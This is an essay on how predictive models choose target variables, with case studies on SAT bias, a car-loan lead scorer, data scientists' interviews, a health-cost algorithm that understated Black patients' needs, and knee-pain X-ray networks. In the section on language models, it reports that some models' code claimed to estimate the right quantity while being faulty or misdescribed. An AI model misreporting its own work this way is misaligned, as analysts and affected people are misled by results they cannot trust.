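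In the year before the study appeared, Black students averaged 429 points on the SAT's reading section, 99 fewer than white students. The College Board, which owns the SAT, told Inside Higher Ed that such gaps reflect unequal education. In Hertweck and colleagues' terms, it attributed the gap to life's bias and denied a measurement gap. The College Board may be right, but an analysis of individual questions cannot show that it is.

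### Surveys of grit

The evidence for grit as an admission criterion is weaker. Friedler and colleagues note that researchers measure grit indirectly, mostly through self-reports, and that these measures have limited precision. Applicants who know what the survey is for also have an incentive to claim perseverance. Even honest applicants have to judge their diligence by comparison with other people's. A pupil at a demanding school where most people study every evening may give a lower rating than an equally diligent pupil at a school where few do. If one group attends demanding schools more often, the survey produces a measurement gap between groups even when everyone answers honestly. The admissions office again cannot tell how much of the observed difference is real and how much comes from the measurement. A survey may still be useful for research in which the answers have no consequences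 for respondents.

### Do test scores predict college grades?

Dorans thinks studying individual test questions is the wrong way to judge how colleges use scores, and recommends checking whether scores predict later performance equally well for different groups. Several recent studies, done after many colleges made the tests optional, have checked this.

Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, combined admission files with transcripts from several of the twelve Ivy-Plus colleges, which are the eight in the Ivy League plus Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford. The records run from 2017 to 2022, according to BestColleges' *New Study Suggests Elite Colleges Should Reinstate SAT/ACT*. Students with the highest possible scores, 1600 on the SAT or 36 on the ACT, had first-year grade averages 0.43 points higher on a 4.0 scale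 than students with 25 on the ACT or a comparable SAT score. By contrast, first-year averages differed by less than 0.1 points between students with a perfect 4.0 from high school and students with a 3.2, according to the Overdeck Family Foundation. With race, gender and socioeconomic status held constant, and both measures put on a common scale, first-year averages rose four times as steeply with test scores as with high school grades.

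Studies of less selective institutions find the reverse. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at a Public University System* uses records of students who entered a large urban system between 2010 and 2019. City Journal's *Which Colleges Need Standardized Tests the Most?* reports that high school grades predicted success much better than test scores did at the system's 11 four-year colleges. A 2020 study from Chicago also found that high school grades predicted graduation more strongly and consistently than test scores did. Elaine Allensworth, one of its authors, told The Brown Daily Herald (*SAT, ACT scores more predictive of academic success at Ivy Plus schools*, 2024) that the study covered a general population of high school students before any college had selected them.

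Selection probably explains much of the disagreement. The most selective colleges admit few people without excellent grades, so school grades vary too little among their students to predict much. An applicant admitted with a 3.2 usually has some other strength that made up for it, which further weakens the relation between school grades and college performance. The studies also measure different outcomes. First-year grades depend on the academic preparation that a test measures, while graduating takes years of attending class and handing in work, which is closer to what school grades reflect. Neither result applies to the other kind of college.

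Texas has commissioned its own study of entrance exams. In July 2026, the College Board, which owns the SAT, announced that researchers at Texas A&M had compared three exams and given the SAT the highest overall score, using results from more than 117,000 SAT takers at 14 public universities (*SAT Ranked Best College Entrance Exam in Texas Study*, 2026). The ranking does not show how much any of the exams adds to the information in high school grades.

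Some selective colleges already read scores in a way that fits neither extreme assumption. *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants* (Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine, 2025) found that elite institutions interpret scores in light of an applicant's background, and that high-achieving applicants from families without a college graduate were 2.4 times as likely to be admitted if they reported their scores. The same score can thus count for more from one applicant than from another, which is roughly the effect of the two cut-offs for the ten applicants. *Should Selective College Admissions be Test-Optional?* defends the practice, arguing that an SAT score is a composite of talent, family resources, school quality and much else.

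### When the outcome is a proxy as well

If a test understated disadvantaged students' ability, we would expect them to do better at college than their scores predict. Friedman and colleagues found instead that students with the same score earned similar first-year grades whatever their background. Older research that Dorans cites found that SAT scores slightly overpredict Black students' college grades, and that high school grades overpredict them by more. Taken at face value, these findings favour the assumption that "what you see is what you get".

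They do so only if college grades record ability accurately. Here m is the amount by which the test understates group B's ability, and n is the amount by which college grades understate it, both on the same scale and relative to group A. Ignoring random error, a student from group A with a score of s earns a grade of s. A student from group B with the same score has an ability of s + m and earns a grade of s + m − n. Researchers therefore see a difference of m − n between the two students' grades.

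So a finding of no difference means that m equals n. Both may be 0, or both may be 0.2. The second case is plausible if the college wants potential. Going to a poor school and working in the evenings may lower a student's test score. The student may then do worse in the first year because the courses build on what other students learned at school and the evening job continues. The test would predict the grades very well, and both would understate the student's potential. By the same arithmetic, overprediction means that n is larger than m. Random error can also produce overprediction, because a high score is partly luck, and in a group with a lower average a larger share of the high scorers were lucky.

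If the college wants good first-year grades for their own sake, these objections don't apply, and the studies of selective colleges give it a strong reason to use test scores. But few colleges would describe their aim that way. A college looking for potential could follow its students for longer and compare test scores with several outcomes, such as anonymously marked exams, graduation, and how much students improve between their first and final years. These outcomes are also proxies, but the same circumstances are unlikely to lower all of them equally. If students from one group started behind others with the same test scores but caught up by their final year, the college would have evidence that first-year grades had understated what they could do.

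## Car loans: how a data science team settles on what to predict

A college can compare several outcomes because it sees its students for years, but many firms have to pick a target variable from whatever their records contain. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a lender that wants to predict "creditworthiness" and instead predicts the probability of a missed payment. Outsiders usually see only the final choice. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) could describe how one team made its choice because one of the two researchers worked at the company as a data scientist for six months of 2017.

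The company was a large American e-commerce and media firm. Its subsidiary CarCorp (all the names are pseudonyms) collected the details of people who wanted a car loan but had little credit history or a low credit score, usually between 300 and 600 on a scale that ends at 850. It sold these details, known as leads, to car dealers. The answers to the six questions below are for the version of the task that the team was working on when the project stopped.

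1. Ideal quality: the "quality" of a lead, roughly how much business it brings the dealer.
2. Recorded inputs: what applicants had entered, such as address, mortgage and employment, and later some tax statistics for their area.
3. Recorded outcome: whether the applicant's credit score is above 500, available for about a tenth of leads.
4. Assumed link: dealers can finance people above 500, and dealers who get such leads remain customers.
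5. Decision: which leads to pass on to dealers.
6. What could show the link to be wrong: records of whom dealers actually financed, or a trial of whether dealers preferred the selected leads.

### From keeping dealers to a score of 500

The project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them. This assumes that dealers stay or leave because of the leads, an assumption the manager stated openly. It is plausible, although a dealer may also leave because of the price.

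The team then had to define "better". Some colleagues judged leads by the applicant's salary, and others by whether the dealer had the desired car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business, and after long discussion the business team settled on "financeability", the chance that a dealer could finance a car for this person. The team also stated this definition explicitly, but it leaves out whether the loan would be good for the borrower. Passi and Barocas report that the team never explicitly debated the ethics of its choices.

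Dealers had different approval rules, so the team first framed the task as a matching problem, predicting which dealer was most likely to finance each lead. The target variable would have been the dealers' past decisions. This version assumes that past approvals show whom a dealer can finance, but they may also reflect the staff's personal preferences. The labels would have been selective as well, since a dealer can only approve or refuse people it knows about. The team dropped the idea, however, because it lacked the data. CarCorp handled nearly two million leads in 2017, but few dealers reported which ones they had financed, and they had little incentive to do so. The data scientists asked the business team to start collecting this data, and both teams looked for a substitute in the meantime.

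The team settled on predicting credit score ranges. Dealers get an applicant's exact score from a credit bureau, but American law barred CarCorp from doing so without the applicant's consent, which applicants had no reason to give to a company that doesn't lend. CarCorp had only an approximate range for about 100,000 leads, some of it self-reported. One business analyst called these figures "never realistic". Still, adding them as an input had improved the firm's predictions of who would get financing, so the business team asked whether machine learning could predict the range for the other 90 per cent of leads. This made the credit score the target instead of an input. The team said openly that a high score would now count as financeable. It apparently didn't state its other assumption, that leads with a known range resemble leads without one, even though only a few of CarCorp's suppliers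 provided ranges.

One supplier used the range 476–525 and another used 451–500 and 501–550, so the ranges could not serve together as labels. The business analysts proposed a cutoff of 500 because, according to market research and, to some extent, word of mouth, a score above 500 greatly improved an applicant's chances. The data scientist could then put everything below 500 into one class and everything above it into another. The analysts stated this assumption and had some evidence for it. But a single cutoff treats all dealers alike, although the matching version had started from the observation that they differ. Nobody in the published account remarks on the change.

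Many leads fell in the range 476–525, which includes people on both sides of the line. The models distinguished between the two groups at best slightly better than a coin toss. Passi and Jackson, in *Trust in Data Science* (2020), apparently describe the same project under other pseudonyms, since the dates and quotations match. They add that the data scientist eventually reached 76 per cent accuracy by deleting every lead in that range.

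The data scientist admitted that this solution was imperfect, but the problem is worse than that. CarCorp wanted predictions for people whose scores it did not know, so it could not tell which ones were near 500 and delete them. The figure of 76 per cent, which is the share of leads classed as above 500 that really were, is also hard to interpret. If three quarters of the remaining leads were above 500, a model that classed every one of them as above 500 would reach 75 per cent.

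The team did catch one mistaken assumption. The data scientist noticed that more than 50,000 applicants earned over $5,000 a month and wanted to "fix" these records as noise, reasoning that people with such salaries don't need this kind of loan. Two senior colleagues objected that someone with a good salary may still have debts or a past bankruptcy. They could object because the data scientist had raised the idea in a meeting. Colleagues don't get the chance to challenge an assumption that someone writes into the code without mentioning it.

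The team next tried free tax statistics by postal area, which did not help. It considered buying data from the credit bureau Experian, but nobody could tell whether they would be useful without buying them. Two months later the project stopped. The data scientist blamed the data, while a business analyst said the trouble was that everyone in the population had poor credit, for any of thousands of possible reasons that aren't recorded on any form. As Passi and Barocas observe, the analyst's reason explains why it is hard to sort people around a score of 500, but not why it is hard to find good leads. By then the analyst was judging the project by its target variable instead of its goal.

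According to *Trust in Data Science*, the director of data science proposed a pilot to see whether lenders considered the leads the model selected to be better. The business team could not see how the model reached its results and did not trust it enough to agree to the pilot.

### Errors along a chain of proxies

Passi and Barocas call the result a chain of proxies. The credit score stands in for the dealer's decision, the decision for financeability, and financeability for quality. None of these substitutions is absurd, but their errors add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each link holds for 90 per cent of leads, and that the errors are independent and equally common in both directions. After two links, the proxy is right for 82 per cent of leads (0.9 × 0.9, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for errors that cancel). After three, it is right for about 76 per cent. A model that predicts the score class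 correctly for 76 per cent of leads in the test set would then be right about quality for only 63 per cent.

The choice of target also affects which applicants dealers see. Under the matching version, someone with a score of 490 has a chance, because some dealer may have financed similar people. Under the version with the line at 500, CarCorp might never pass this person on. But the matching version repeats the dealers' habits, including any prejudices, while the line could bring them people with a score of 510 whom they used to overlook. Passi and Barocas leave open which concern is more serious, and nobody at CarCorp chose between them. The team changed its target because of missing data, the cost of new data and the models' poor accuracy.

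### How other data scientists change their targets

CarCorp is only one company, and its project failed. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, about how they had chosen targets in past projects. They also gave the interviewees an invented task, such as choosing an outcome to identify students who are "academically at-risk". "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making do with the materials at hand. The interviewees did this by starting with an outcome already in their data, looking at the results, and then adjusting or replacing the target.

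They balanced five criteria:

- validity;
- predictive performance;
- simplicity, which includes whether colleagues can understand the target;
- portability, or whether the same definition works at another school or clinic;
- the resources that the target requires.

The interviewees were stricter about predictive performance than about validity. Several set a fixed minimum for performance. One required an AUC of at least 0.7, meaning that the model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it at least 70 per cent of the time (guessing gives 50). But they often gave up some validity for a simpler or cheaper target. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that this is because predictive performance is a single number, whereas judging validity takes several kinds of evidence.

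Some interviewees switched targets when the first proved hard to predict. One was modeling complications of diabetes and started with heart disease. The model predicted it badly, so the interviewee switched to kidney function, which was more closely related to the available biomarkers. But some of these biomarkers were also close to the definition of the new outcome, so the model may have performed better partly because it was predicting the outcome from itself. The interviewee accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have been stricter with a model for clinical use. Guerdan and colleagues count CarCorp's move from dealer decisions to credit scores as the same kind of swap.

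Others combined several variables. One interviewee wanted to measure students' "academic work ethic" and defined it as

work ethic = actual school grades − grades predicted from test scores.

If students with a certain test score average 3.2 and one of them has a 2.8, that student's work ethic is −0.4. Some evidence supported the measure. Students with low values were more willing to copy homework in a class the interviewee taught, and the values fitted later data on who stayed in college and graduated. But the formula relies on the test, just as the admissions office did. If the test understates one group's ability, that group's grades will exceed the prediction, and the formula will count the test's error as hard work.

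Combined targets can also fail for social reasons. Another interviewee built a model that inferred students' "engagement" from several outcomes. Software engineers and product managers distrusted it when it indicated that their new features had not improved engagement, and the interviewee went back to single outcomes that they regarded as hard data.

A third approach, which Guerdan and colleagues call bridging, would have suited CarCorp. An interviewee at an online mathematics platform needed to know which students were poor readers but had reading test scores from only a small fraction of schools. The team trained a model to estimate reading ability from how students worked through an early lesson, and checked the estimates against the scores it had. CarCorp had approvals from a few dealers, too few to train a matching model but perhaps enough to check whether 500 was the right cutoff.

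### Do practitioners mistake measurement for prediction?

Guerdan and colleagues compare these interviews with Mussgnug's argument about a "predictive reframing" in machine learning. Researchers who use satellite images to find out how poor a region is have a measurement problem, since the poverty already exists and they want to know its extent. However, they describe their work as predicting poverty, and their model predicts the value of a particular poverty measure. They can then judge the model by how well its predictions match that measure, without evaluating whether the measure captures poverty.

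The interviews support part of this. Many of the tasks were measurement problems, such as scoring the "authenticity" of a student's writing, and the interviewees relied heavily on predictive performance to judge their work. But they also thought about validity, usually without using the term. One pointed out that a patient may spend twelve hours in an emergency department because it is understaffed. Another printed out student essays and asked former teachers to explain the marks the essays had received.

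The clearest counterexample is a model meant to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease in a general clinic. It predicted test results accurately, but the interviewee then realized that only patients who already looked ill to a doctor had been tested, while the clinic would use the model on everybody. The team found no workable remedy and gave up the project despite the model's accuracy.

So Mussgnug seems to be right about what standard evaluation rewards, but wrong if the argument implies that practitioners don't notice what it leaves out. The evidence that they do notice is modest, because Guerdan and colleagues recruited the interviewees through their own professional networks and asked them how they knew they had picked the "right" target, a question likely to make people recall their more careful moments. Noticing a problem also doesn't always change the outcome, as the switch from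 heart disease to kidney function shows.

### When a language model formulates the problem

Analysts increasingly ask language models to write this kind of analysis. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether the resulting code predicts the right target for the decision. They focused on what they call decision dependency, where past decisions have affected the outcomes in the data.

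The paper's main example is a child-welfare hotline, where workers decide which calls to investigate. They need to know the risk to a child if nobody investigates, but the records also include children whose families were investigated and then received help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one type of family has a 60 per cent risk of a second report without an investigation and 10 per cent with one, and that workers have investigated 90 per cent of these cases. The recorded rate is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 15 per cent. Another type has a 20 per cent risk without an investigation and 10 per cent with one, and workers have investigated 10 per cent of the cases, so the recorded rate is 19 per cent. A model trained on all the records will rank the second type as more dangerous, and workers who follow it will ignore the families that most need an investigation.

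The model learns the average label E[Y | X], while the decision requires E[Y(0) | X], where Y(0) is the outcome without intervention. One remedy is to train only on cases that nobody investigated. This works if, among families with the same recorded features, the decision to investigate was unrelated to what would have happened without an investigation, and if workers left some families of every type uninvestigated. The first condition fails if, for example, workers reacted to something in the caller's voice that nobody wrote down.

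Zhang and Coston used two further tasks: predicting what patients' health care would cost if they were not enrolled in a care programme, and predicting what jobseekers would earn without a training course. They tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Six were available in August 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and five newer ones were available in September, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each model answered each version of the request 30 times. A language model graded the code without running it. In a check on the newer models, its grades for the choice of target matched a human's in 104 of 105 cases. The table shows how often the code estimated the outcome without intervention.

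| What the request contained | Models | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and data only | August | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Task and data only | September | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Also how decisions may affect outcomes | August | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Also how decisions may affect outcomes | September | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Also the exact target, assumption and procedure | August | 99% | 100% | 99% |
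| Also the exact target, assumption and procedure | September | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without guidance, even the newer models got the target wrong in 77 per cent of the child-welfare answers and 98 per cent of the health-care answers. Claude Opus 5.5 got it right in 24 of 30 child-welfare answers, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Zhang and Coston suspect that the employment results are better because the data come from a well-known study that the models may have seen in training.

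In 57 per cent of the newer models' unguided child-welfare answers, the text explained that past decisions distort the outcomes, but the code did not correct for this. Of these 86 answers, 63 included a warning that the code did not estimate the risk without intervention. The warning makes the failure seem less serious, because the request had asked for a model of the recorded outcome and an analyst who read the warning could correct the code. An analyst who only ran the code would not learn of the problem. Some of the older models' answers were more directly misleading. When the request explained how decisions affect outcomes, 8 per cent of their answers claimed to estimate the right quantity but had faulty code or misdescribed it, compared with 0.15 per cent for the newer models.

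The study does not test how well language models choose among rival proxies, which is the choice CarCorp faced, because every request named the column to predict. In the health-care task that column was cost, which Zhang and Coston acknowledge is an imperfect proxy for need, and code that they counted as correct still predicted cost.

### Checks before training, and whether they help

In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2023), Coston, Kawakami and colleagues proposed a framework for checking whether a predictive algorithm and its evaluation measure what they are supposed to. According to Zhang and Coston, the problems it covers include decision dependency and a mismatch between the people studied and the people affected. CarCorp's deleted leads would be an example of that mismatch. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML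 Fairness* (2023) mentions a simple test of predictive validity but lists full protocols for judging a target as future work.

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, want the team to ask first what the decision will do. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella only needs a forecast, since the umbrella does not affect the rain and its benefit is already known. A doctor choosing a drug needs to know what difference the drug makes, or E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], where Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes with and without treatment. Selecting people by predicted risk can produce a different group from selecting them by how much they would benefit. An American programme gave training and job-search help to the unemployed people who seemed likely to stay on benefits longest, and a study that Liu and colleagues cite found that the predicted time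 on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the help achieved. Choosing those at highest risk may still be right if the aim is to help the worst-off, but the team should then state that aim. The target that Zhang and Coston counted as correct therefore does not suit every aim.

For CarCorp, the corresponding question is whether sending a dealer different leads makes the dealer more likely to stay. The company couldn't learn this from any credit score, but it could have sent selected leads to some dealers and ordinary ones to others, and compared how many in each group renewed.

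Liu and colleagues also say that a team should formulate the problem with the people concerned before it looks at any data. Guerdan and colleagues doubt that this is realistic. They compare fixing the target before training to blindfolding someone who has to work with whatever is lying around, and note that data scientists in an earlier study feared such rules would make it hard to respond to new difficulties. They prefer that teams set a minimum standard for each criterion in advance, so that validity doesn't decline gradually as the target changes. This seems the better rule for a firm like CarCorp, since it could not have known how few dealers would share their decisions. It could still have decided early on that any substitute target had to agree with most of the dealer decisions it did have.

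There is little evidence yet on whether such checks change what teams do. Zhang and Coston derived guidelines from their experiment, such as naming the target and the training population in the request and then checking which records the code uses. They have not tested these guidelines in real projects. Liu and colleagues call for more research on how teams work. Guerdan and colleagues cite earlier findings that fairness toolkits had limited use in practice because their makers designed them for technical staff working alone, while the actual work involved several departments.

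The tools analysts use seem to affect their choices. Zhang and Coston cite a randomized study from Anthropic in which researchers instructed AI agents to favour a particular outcome measure, and 92 per cent of the expert analysts working with them chose that measure. If analysts defer to an agent this readily, a check built into the agent's instructions may have more effect than a guideline for analysts. But analysts will probably accept a poor target from an agent just as readily.

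## Health care: spending recorded in place of need

CarCorp's project ended before any dealer used the model, but American health systems did put a model with a convenient target into use. Their "high-risk care management" programmes give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help with coordinating treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems rely on software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used tools and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

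The six questions have these answers:

1. Ideal quality: health need, on the further assumption that the patients with the greatest need benefit most from the programme.
2. Recorded inputs: the previous year's insurance claims, with age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. The developer left out race.
3. Recorded outcome: the patient's total medical costs in the following year.
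4. Assumed link: equally sick patients cost the same, which requires that they have equal access to care.
5. Decision: the system automatically identifies patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and asks the doctors of those above the 55th to consider it.
6. What could show the link to be wrong: a comparison of the health of Black and white patients who have the same score.

### Patients with equal scores

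Obermeyer and colleagues made this comparison at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the outcome it was built to predict, and the patients' later health records. Outside researchers seldom have access to all of this for a commercial product.

Their test was whether a given score R goes with the same average health H in both groups:

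E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white].

They first measured H by the number of chronic conditions active in the year the score was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Among patients with equal scores, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was also 5.7 mmHg higher. Their HbA1c, a blood test for the severity of diabetes, was 0.6 percentage points higher, a difference that earlier research associates with 30 per cent higher mortality.

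To measure the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a correction. They swapped a white patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it if the Black patient was sicker, and repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally healthy. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

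The second figure, which is often quoted, is best understood as a measure of how far the selection was from one based on actual illness. It isn't what a better algorithm would achieve, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which nobody knows when the scores are calculated.

### Accurate predictions of unequal spending

The algorithm was good at predicting cost, the task its developer had set. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995; in the top 5 per cent of scores, they cost $35,541 and $34,059. The equation above therefore roughly holds if cost replaces H, and an auditor who checked only the target variable would have found almost nothing wrong.

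Both findings can be true because Black patients at the hospital cost less on average than equally sick White patients. The difference was $1,801 per year with the number of chronic conditions held constant, or $1,144 with the specific illnesses held constant instead.

Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending for a white patient and $1,600 for a Black patient. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five would both cost $8,000. A model that predicts cost perfectly would give them the same score, although the Black patient is sicker. In the error decomposition, the recording error b(X) is lower for Black patients, and training reproduces it.

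Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent this. Removing the depot from the ratings model helped only because the depot could not be inferred from the rest of the record. Here, however, the inputs included the previous year's costs. A patient who had trouble getting care last year will probably have trouble again, so low past spending helps the model predict low future spending.

Comparing average costs would also have been misleading, because it might have suggested that Black patients at the hospital received more care than white patients. Black patients had higher costs, $8,442 against $7,540 on average, but they also had more active chronic conditions, 1.9 against 1.2 on average.

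All of these patients had insurance, so "equal access" has to mean more than being insured. Obermeyer and colleagues describe two broad explanations for the difference in spending. One is poverty, which makes it harder to travel to a clinic, take time off work or find child care. The other is the relationship between patients and doctors. In a randomized trial they cite, Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black. Black patients also had lower costs for specialists and planned surgical stays, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

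Jacobs and Wallach describe the fault as one of content validity, because costs reflect both a patient's health and their access to care, while need reflects only health. They add that the low share of Black patients among those selected was itself a warning sign, since racial differences in health in the United States would suggest a high share. Someone with a list of the people selected and some knowledge of public health could notice this without access to the algorithm.

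### Three labels for the same programme

Cost was a considered choice, since the programmes are partly meant to save money and insurers record costs completely and in a uniform format. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms in 2016, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals and government agencies built similar models.

However, predicting cost is less useful than it seems, even for a health system that wants to save money. According to the evidence that Obermeyer and colleagues review, care management increases some kinds of spending, such as primary care, and saves money mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital. A patient on an expensive but stable treatment may therefore have high costs that care management can't reduce.

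The researchers trained three new models on two thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. The models had the same kind of inputs, again without race, and differed only in the label: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of active chronic conditions (those that flared up during the year). The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each model ranked highest. The middle columns give this group's share of all costs and all active conditions.

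| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own label, but only by a few percentage points. The share of Black patients, however, nearly doubles between the first row and the last. A team that compared these models only by predictive performance could regard them as nearly interchangeable and choose whichever label was easiest to obtain.

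The second column matters most for a health system that wants to prevent emergencies. The model trained on illness finds almost as much avoidable cost as the one trained on total cost, 18.2 against 18.7 per cent, and the difference is within the margin of error. Such a system would therefore lose little by predicting illness. Predicting illness would work less well than predicting total cost for finding the most expensive patients for another purpose, such as budgeting.

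Doctors made the final decision on enrolment, so they could have corrected for the scores, but they did so only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent if the same number of patients had been drawn at random from each score level. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent. A human reviewer is a weak safeguard against a bad label if the label also determines which patients the reviewer considers.

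Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the developer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data of about 3.7 million insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The researchers agreed to work unpaid with the developer on a version it could release. The 2019 article describes this release as a goal.

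This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the disparity, because little else in the model changed. It is weaker evidence that the new scores track need. The check counted chronic conditions, and the new label was built partly from a health measure that probably relied on much the same records. A model usually looks better when it is tested against a measure similar to the one it was trained to predict.

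### Diagnoses depend on access too

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that choosing better labels can fix label bias, and the experiment supports this. But the replacement label counts a chronic condition only after a doctor has recorded it, so it may miss more conditions in patients who see doctors less often. The Black patients at this hospital averaged 4.31 outpatient visits a year and the white patients 4.94, although the Black patients were sicker.

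If doctors recorded 90 per cent of white patients' conditions and 80 per cent of Black patients' conditions (both rates are invented for illustration), the 3.8 and 4.8 conditions recorded at the 97th percentile would correspond to about 4.2 and 6.0 actual conditions. The real gap would then be wider than the original finding, and a model trained on diagnoses would still underestimate Black patients' needs, though perhaps by less than the cost model does.

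The error could also go the other way. Black patients had nearly twice as many emergency visits, 0.35 a year against 0.19, and more hospital stays. Doctors record diagnoses then too, and a condition that becomes an emergency is more likely to count as active than one that regular appointments keep under control. It isn't clear from the counts which effect is larger.

Researchers who work with health records treat such effects as normal. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) simulates who ends up in a hospital's electronic records using likely influences from earlier studies, including income, education, employment, stable housing, insurance, race, age and self-reported health. Most of these also affect the cost of a patient's care. Measuring need by diagnoses instead of bills therefore removes some sources of error, such as differences in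 how much treatment diagnosed patients receive, but keeps others.

In a comment in *Nature*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) recommend that modellers draw these relations as a causal graph, with an arrow from each factor to whatever it influences. If the data don't include access to care, modellers should at least work out how ethnicity might affect access and how access might affect costs, then test how much their results change as the unmeasured influence grows. Kusner and Loftus also point out that several graphs can fit the same data, so the arrows need support from experiments or knowledge of the field.

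### Training on pain instead of the standard grade

Two of the same researchers, Mullainathan and Obermeyer, later tried a more radical change of label with Pierson, Cutler and Leskovec. Black patients with osteoarthritis of the knee report more pain than white patients, even when radiologists see equally severe damage on X-rays. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the knee may be more damaged in ways the standard grade misses. These explanations call for different treatment, because surgery can help only if the cause is in the knee.

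The usual approach would be to train a model to reproduce the radiologist's grade. Slides from the National Academies give a practical reason: every hospital has X-rays with a radiologist's interpretation, while X-rays paired with patients' reports of pain are much harder to find. But a model trained on the grade will also miss whatever the grade misses. The standard Kellgren–Lawrence grade runs from 0 to 4 and was developed decades ago in white British populations.

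The team instead trained a neural network to predict, from the X-ray alone, how much pain a patient reported in that knee. They used the radiologists' findings only as secondary training targets, to steer the network towards medically relevant features. The data covered 4,172 patients from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running American study, and the team set aside 1,295 of them for the final test.

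On a 100-point pain scale, Black patients in the test group scored 10.6 points worse than the other patients. Among patients with the same standard grade, the gap was 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9 per cent of the original gap. Among patients with the same network prediction, the gap was 6.1 points, so the prediction accounted for 43 per cent, or 4.7 times as much as the grade (95 per cent confidence interval 3.2 to 11.8). The prediction also accounted for 2.0 times as much of the gap by income as the grade did, and 3.6 times as much of the gap by education.

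The network predicted pain poorly by ordinary standards, explaining 16 per cent of the variation, against 10 per cent for the standard grade. To check their methods, the researchers also trained a network to predict the grade itself, and it explained 87 per cent of the variation in the grade. An engineer who chose the easiest target to predict would have picked the grade and lost the information about Black patients' knees.

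If surgeons considered knees for surgery when they had both severe pain and severe damage, replacing the grade with the network's measure would raise the share of Black patients' knees that qualify from 11 to 22 per cent. The researchers call this analysis speculative because they had no data on how surgeons decide or whether the additional patients would benefit.

### Is the pain in the knee?

Reported pain is also a proxy. It depends on mood, sleep and what a person is used to, and two people with the same pain may choose different numbers. The design partly protects against this because the network's only input is the X-ray. If a habit of reporting more pain leaves no trace in the image, the network cannot predict it, and it averages out like any other random error. The inference in the slides is that if the knee image predicts the pain, the pain is in the knee.

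This inference fails if the picture contains traces of something other than the knee's condition. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) demonstrated the danger by training networks on X-rays from the same Osteoarthritis Initiative to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. According to ZME Science, the networks were right 73 per cent of the time for beer and 63 per cent for beans, though nobody thinks that avoiding beans shows in the knee. Dartmouth Health, where the study was led, attributes the results to "shortcut learning", in which a model relies on subtle patterns in the data with no medical meaning.

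The knee-pain team had tested for several shortcuts. When it trained the network on four of the study's five hospitals and tested it on the fifth, the prediction still accounted for 31 per cent of the racial gap on average, against 7 per cent for the standard grade, so a quirk of one hospital's equipment can't explain the result. The prediction also remained related to pain among patients of the same race, income and education.

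The second check is less conclusive than it seems. In a linear model, the part of the gap that a severity measure accounts for is

b × (the groups' difference in average predicted severity),

where b is how strongly the prediction relates to pain among patients of the same group. The check shows that b is well above zero. But if the network had partly learned to recognize Black patients' X-rays and predict more pain for them, the difference in average predictions would be too large, and the product with it.

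In another experiment, the team trained a network without any Black patients, so it could not have learned to associate their X-rays with more pain. It still reduced the gap by about 21 per cent, 2.3 times as much as the standard grade did. Networks trained on equally large but mixed groups reduced it 4.9 times as much as the grade on average. The researchers think that these networks learned from the mixed data to recognise signs of damage that are more common in Black patients. That is plausible, but a shortcut could account for some of the difference. A cautious reading is that damage visible on the X-ray explains between a fifth and two fifths of the gap, at least twice as much as the standard grade explains.

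### When a second proxy is informative

Every available label for need is a proxy, so no choice of label removes the problem. A health system can still compare several proxies, and it learns more from the comparison if their errors have different causes.

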